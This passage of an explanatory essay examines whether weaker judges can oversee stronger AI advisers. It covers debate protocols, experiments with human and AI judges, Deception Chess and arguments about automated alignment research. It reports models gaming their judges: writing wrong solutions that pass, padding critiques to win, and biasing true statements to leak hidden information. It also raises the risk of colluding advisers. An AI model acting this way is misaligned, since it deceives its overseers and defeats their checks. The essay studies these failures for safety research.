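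Consensus sampling fails entirely when all the models share a flaw, and Kalai and colleagues say it gives no protection if every model is unsafe. They argue that models built by different groups with different methods are more likely to fail independently. This is a reasonable hope for planted flaws, because if three of five models are assumed safe, an attacker would have to plant the same flaw in at least three. It is less convincing for ordinary errors, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts designed to break a model's safety training work on many models.

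More varied models also tend to overlap less, so the method abstains more often. As one workaround, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small model that people have better reason to trust write the answer, using short hints from larger models. Much like the chess player, the small model would then have to decide which hints to use from far stronger advisers.

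## Can people or other AIs judge advice they could not produce?

A small model choosing among hints from larger ones is in the same position as the city's engineers, who have to decide whether to follow a flood plan they could not have worked out themselves. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let a weaker judge, human or AI, assess the work of a stronger adviser. These methods rely on checking often being easier than doing. A certificate is the ideal case, because the judge only has to do some arithmetic. Most advice comes without one, so the judge needs other help.

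*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an engineer who reads the AI's recommendation and asks it questions is taking part in what researchers call a consultancy. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. The best-known alternative adds an opponent.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for two AIs and a human judge. Both AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses.

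"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AIs where to go on holiday and judges their answers. The first AI recommends Alaska and the second recommends Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. The first AI then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which seems to rule it out. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge then only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough. They don't have to compare every possible destination, because an AI that recommends a poor one loses to an opponent that names a better one.

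Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AIs. An AI that has learned to win such debates should give a good opening answer, so its users can skip the debate.

The proposal depends on its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI that recommends the dikes while knowing that the barrier is better has to defend a false statement somewhere, and its opponent can keep attacking that statement. Otherwise, the more persuasive liar wins. The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to a weak classifier. With six pixels revealed, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the programs could reveal only genuine pixels, while an AI arguing in sentences can make false statements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward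 modeling* (2018) soon asked whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Finding the wrong step

A short debate can sometimes settle a long argument. Suppose the barrier's price of €120 million is the sum of 1,024 items, and the second AI objects that the total is wrong. The first AI has to state one subtotal for the first 512 items and another for the rest. If the total is wrong, either at least one subtotal is also wrong or the two don't add up to the total. The second AI points to a subtotal it says is wrong, and the first AI splits that one again. After ten splits, one item is left, and the judge checks its invoice.

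Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They also proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. With a single adviser, the same judge can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates that the amount of a debate the judge has to read grows at most with the logarithm of the size of the disputed computation, so doubling the list of items adds only a fixed amount of reading.

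All this assumes that the second AI can find the wrong subtotal. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with cases where it can't, such as one involving prime numbers. Quick tests can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding a divisor. Suppose the first AI insists that such a number is prime, splits the possible divisors into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The second AI knows that at least one claim is false, but to find out which, it would have to find a divisor, which could take far too long. It has to guess which claim to challenge and will probably lose, even though it is right. An AI could hide a mistake in a long flood analysis in the same way.

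In the paper's revised game, the second AI gives each claim a probability of being true, rather than having to locate the mistake. The first AI then has to pick one of those probabilities and dispute it. Under these rules, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes stability, meaning roughly that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

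Another refinement, doubly-efficient debate, covers arguments in which some steps are human judgments. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates it, the first AI gives a probability for each step, and the second can stop the debate and dispute one of them. The judge then collects enough human judgments on that step to see which AI is right. The number needed doesn't depend on how long the argument is. It is 192d² log 100, where d is 150 times a measure of how strongly the answer depends on the human judgments. If that measure is 1, the judge needs at least 19 million. Proofs of this kind often use much larger constants than necessary, but the city couldn't rely on this guarantee as it stands.

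Holland and colleagues address a different gap, which is that a debater can usually win with many different true arguments and can choose among them for its own reasons. In the city's debate, an AI might argue correctly for the barrier but always choose examples that also make a larger port look attractive. They prove that a debater can bias its statements so slightly that it doesn't lose, while the information it conveys about something else can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest also checking for small biases that persist from round to round, which limits how much a debater can do this but doesn't prevent it entirely.

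### What the experiments found

To test debate, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They can hide the evidence from the judge, choose a weaker model as the judge, or use human judges who know little about the subject. They then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when answering alone or after a consultancy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about stories that the judges had not read, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that this advantage weakened in later work when the judge could also read the passage. So part of the benefit seems to have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, rather than from helping the judge reason.

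*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also tested AI judges.

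| Judge | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain in the first row, from 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate to 53 after it, is statistically significant but modest. The 95% interval for accuracy after the debate runs from about 47% to 67%, so people who had read a debate were not clearly more accurate than a coin toss. The group with one adviser also started 10 points higher, which left it less room to improve, and the 9-point gap between the two groups at the end could easily be due to chance. Voting helped more than talking the question over after the debate, which hardly changed people's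 accuracy.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though possibly by chance, and the small model Gemma went from judging fairly well to guessing. AI judges are a poor replacement for the engineers if they can be persuaded to abandon correct answers.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged the solution. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that balances wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong solutions. These critics were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked their claims. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.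 The judges there checked less than they did without a critic and mostly summarised its opinion. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable gain, so a single critique may be enough.

The pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring in advance whether the critic beats the judge. To do that, the city would need flood plans with known answers.

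Judging is harder during training, when the model being judged can learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model deciding which solutions to reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then added a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. It also stayed near its peak for much longer. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

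However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour, and it soon won almost every time, even when the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this, though some real flaws take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the players. If they are right, the central claim of 2018 is true only of a carefully balanced game.

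Some judges may do better when advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together step by step. The weakest judges scored 6.3% higher on average than with debate, while two stronger tiers of judges scored 3.7% and 2.8% lower. But advisers who cooperate could also collude against the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises the same worry about debate, which assumes that the two sides really are opponents.

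### From known answers to unknown ones

There is a good argument that these results should carry over to questions nobody can answer, since the judge in an experiment doesn't know the answer either. If debate works because each side exposes the other's false statements, it shouldn't matter whether the experimenters know the answer.

But debaters can often say more when an answer key exists. If a question has a known answer, somebody once found evidence that settled it, and a capable debater can often find or reconstruct that evidence. No debater can find evidence that settles which storms will come in the next thirty years. Irving and colleagues accept that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The city's debaters could still argue about the reasons for a forecast, and the engineers might learn a lot from them, but the forecast would remain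 a guess, though a better-examined one.

Debate also exposes only the mistakes that the two sides disagree about. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model. If both of the city's debaters accept the map, neither will mention that the quay is 40 centimetres too low, and the judge won't hear about it however thoroughly they debate everything else. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, although they often make the same mistakes too. Instructing a debater to attack the map might help more, since a debater rewarded for finding flaws is more likely to question things it would otherwise accept.

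Deciding how to weigh shellfish beds against lives raises a different problem, because each side can truthfully defend its own weights. The judge's vote then reflects which weights the judge prefers.

### Deception Chess

Chess offers a test in which some advisers actually try to mislead. In 2023, volunteers played two games of Deception Chess, a human version of an experiment that Miller and colleagues had proposed in 2020. A weak player faced a stronger computer opponent and took advice from three people who were also stronger than the player. One adviser was honest and two wanted the player to lose. The player knew this, but not which adviser was honest. All four talked in an online chat throughout the game.

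In the first game, the advisers were perhaps 700 rating points stronger than the player, a large but not overwhelming gap. The deceptive advisers began by suggesting good moves to earn trust. The player won, partly because the computer made mistakes.

The win is weaker evidence than it looks, because at the end the player was 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. Honest experts can also be wrong, and their best ideas can look like attempts to deceive. At one point the honest adviser argued for an aggressive queen move, but the player followed a deceiver who argued against it, and later analysis showed that the deceiver's move was better. The honest adviser also proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simpler ending, which everybody found suspicious.

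In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were much stronger, rated about 1900. One of the liars suggested capturing a rook, and the honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder. Time was short, so the player took the rook, lost the queen and was soon checkmated. The player had also misread the notation several times and wrongly thought there was only one liar. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead because the player couldn't follow, so they argued from general principles, which a liar can do as easily as an honest adviser.

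This fits the worry that debate fails when the gap in skill is too wide, but two games can't establish it, and the organiser never arranged a third. One win in two is compatible with a true win rate of anywhere from 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the gap in skill, the opponent and the player's grasp of the rules. Nobody played the same computer without advisers, so we can't tell whether the advice helped.

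### Judging research proposals

A chess engine can grade moves after a game, but no equivalent tool can determine which of two research projects deserves funding. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices in AI safety research, using experts' opinions as the standard.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time, and the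 worst about 41%.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%. Even Fable 5's result is therefore only just better than guessing, and a score a little under 50% doesn't mean that a model tends to prefer the worse option.

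Some of the failures look fixable. Fable 5 matched the label on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it matched only about a quarter of the other 18. The models seem to have rewarded proposals for answering the question closely, against their instructions. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The human raters also had the advantage of being able to talk to a colleague and correct a misreading.

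More basically, nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth funding. The 77% measures agreement among experts, and only on pairs that one of them found clear. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A model that scored 100% would have learned to predict these experts on easy cases. The city could build a similar test from flood engineers' opinions of old plans, but it too would have to ask whether the engineers were right.

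### The case against relying on oversight

TASTE is about the kind of work that worries Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026). In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they examine a plan to have AIs do much of the research needed to show that the next AI is safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, also co-wrote the original debate proposal.

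Some research tasks lack clear criteria for success, and people's judgment on some of these tasks is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with both problems "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. An AI trained on people's approval will learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but in AI safety an overoptimistic assessment may not be tested until a dangerous system is released.

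They give two reasons why debate and similar methods may not solve this. First, breaking a hard question into parts may leave some parts that still need difficult judgment, and experts may disagree about those too.

The second concerns how to combine the parts. Debate works best on a chain of reasoning, where one faulty step defeats the argument. A safety assessment weighs many uncertain pieces of evidence that may share a weakness. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that an AI is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies make safety 99.9% likely. If all ten rely on the same assumption and amount to one study, the probability is 67%. Even if every study were sound, a judge who checked each one separately would get the wrong overall probability. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method handles this satisfactorily.

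Bowkis and colleagues fear that training against a fallible judge will concentrate errors where the judge can't see them. The strongest reply is Kenton and colleagues' finding that this happened when they trained without a critic, but that adding one largely prevented it. They also argue that debate has a better chance than other remedies of keeping up with more capable models, because the critic is the same model it criticises, so both improve together. Debate can also be useful when some parts of a question remain hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a task helps as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

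This is a good answer to the worry about hidden errors, at least in mathematics. It doesn't address the problem of combining evidence, because each solution in that experiment was either right or wrong.

Another reply is that a lot of safety research can avoid fallible judges. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in models, including deception and flattery, and measured success with public tests. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and they also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not trained against. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these faults partly because a test, rather than a person, could decide whether a fix had worked, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of tasks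 where no test can do this. The two papers differ more on how much of the important work is measurable than on what AIs can do.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would help settle this. Researchers could give non-experts a task that experts can grade, with evidence that overlaps in complicated ways, and see whether debate or some newer method improves the non-experts' judgment. They could also use research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff. In a flood defence trial, researchers might give council members the surveys and forecasts for a barrier finished decades ago, several of them based on the same faulty map, and test whether a debate leads the members to notice the shared error.
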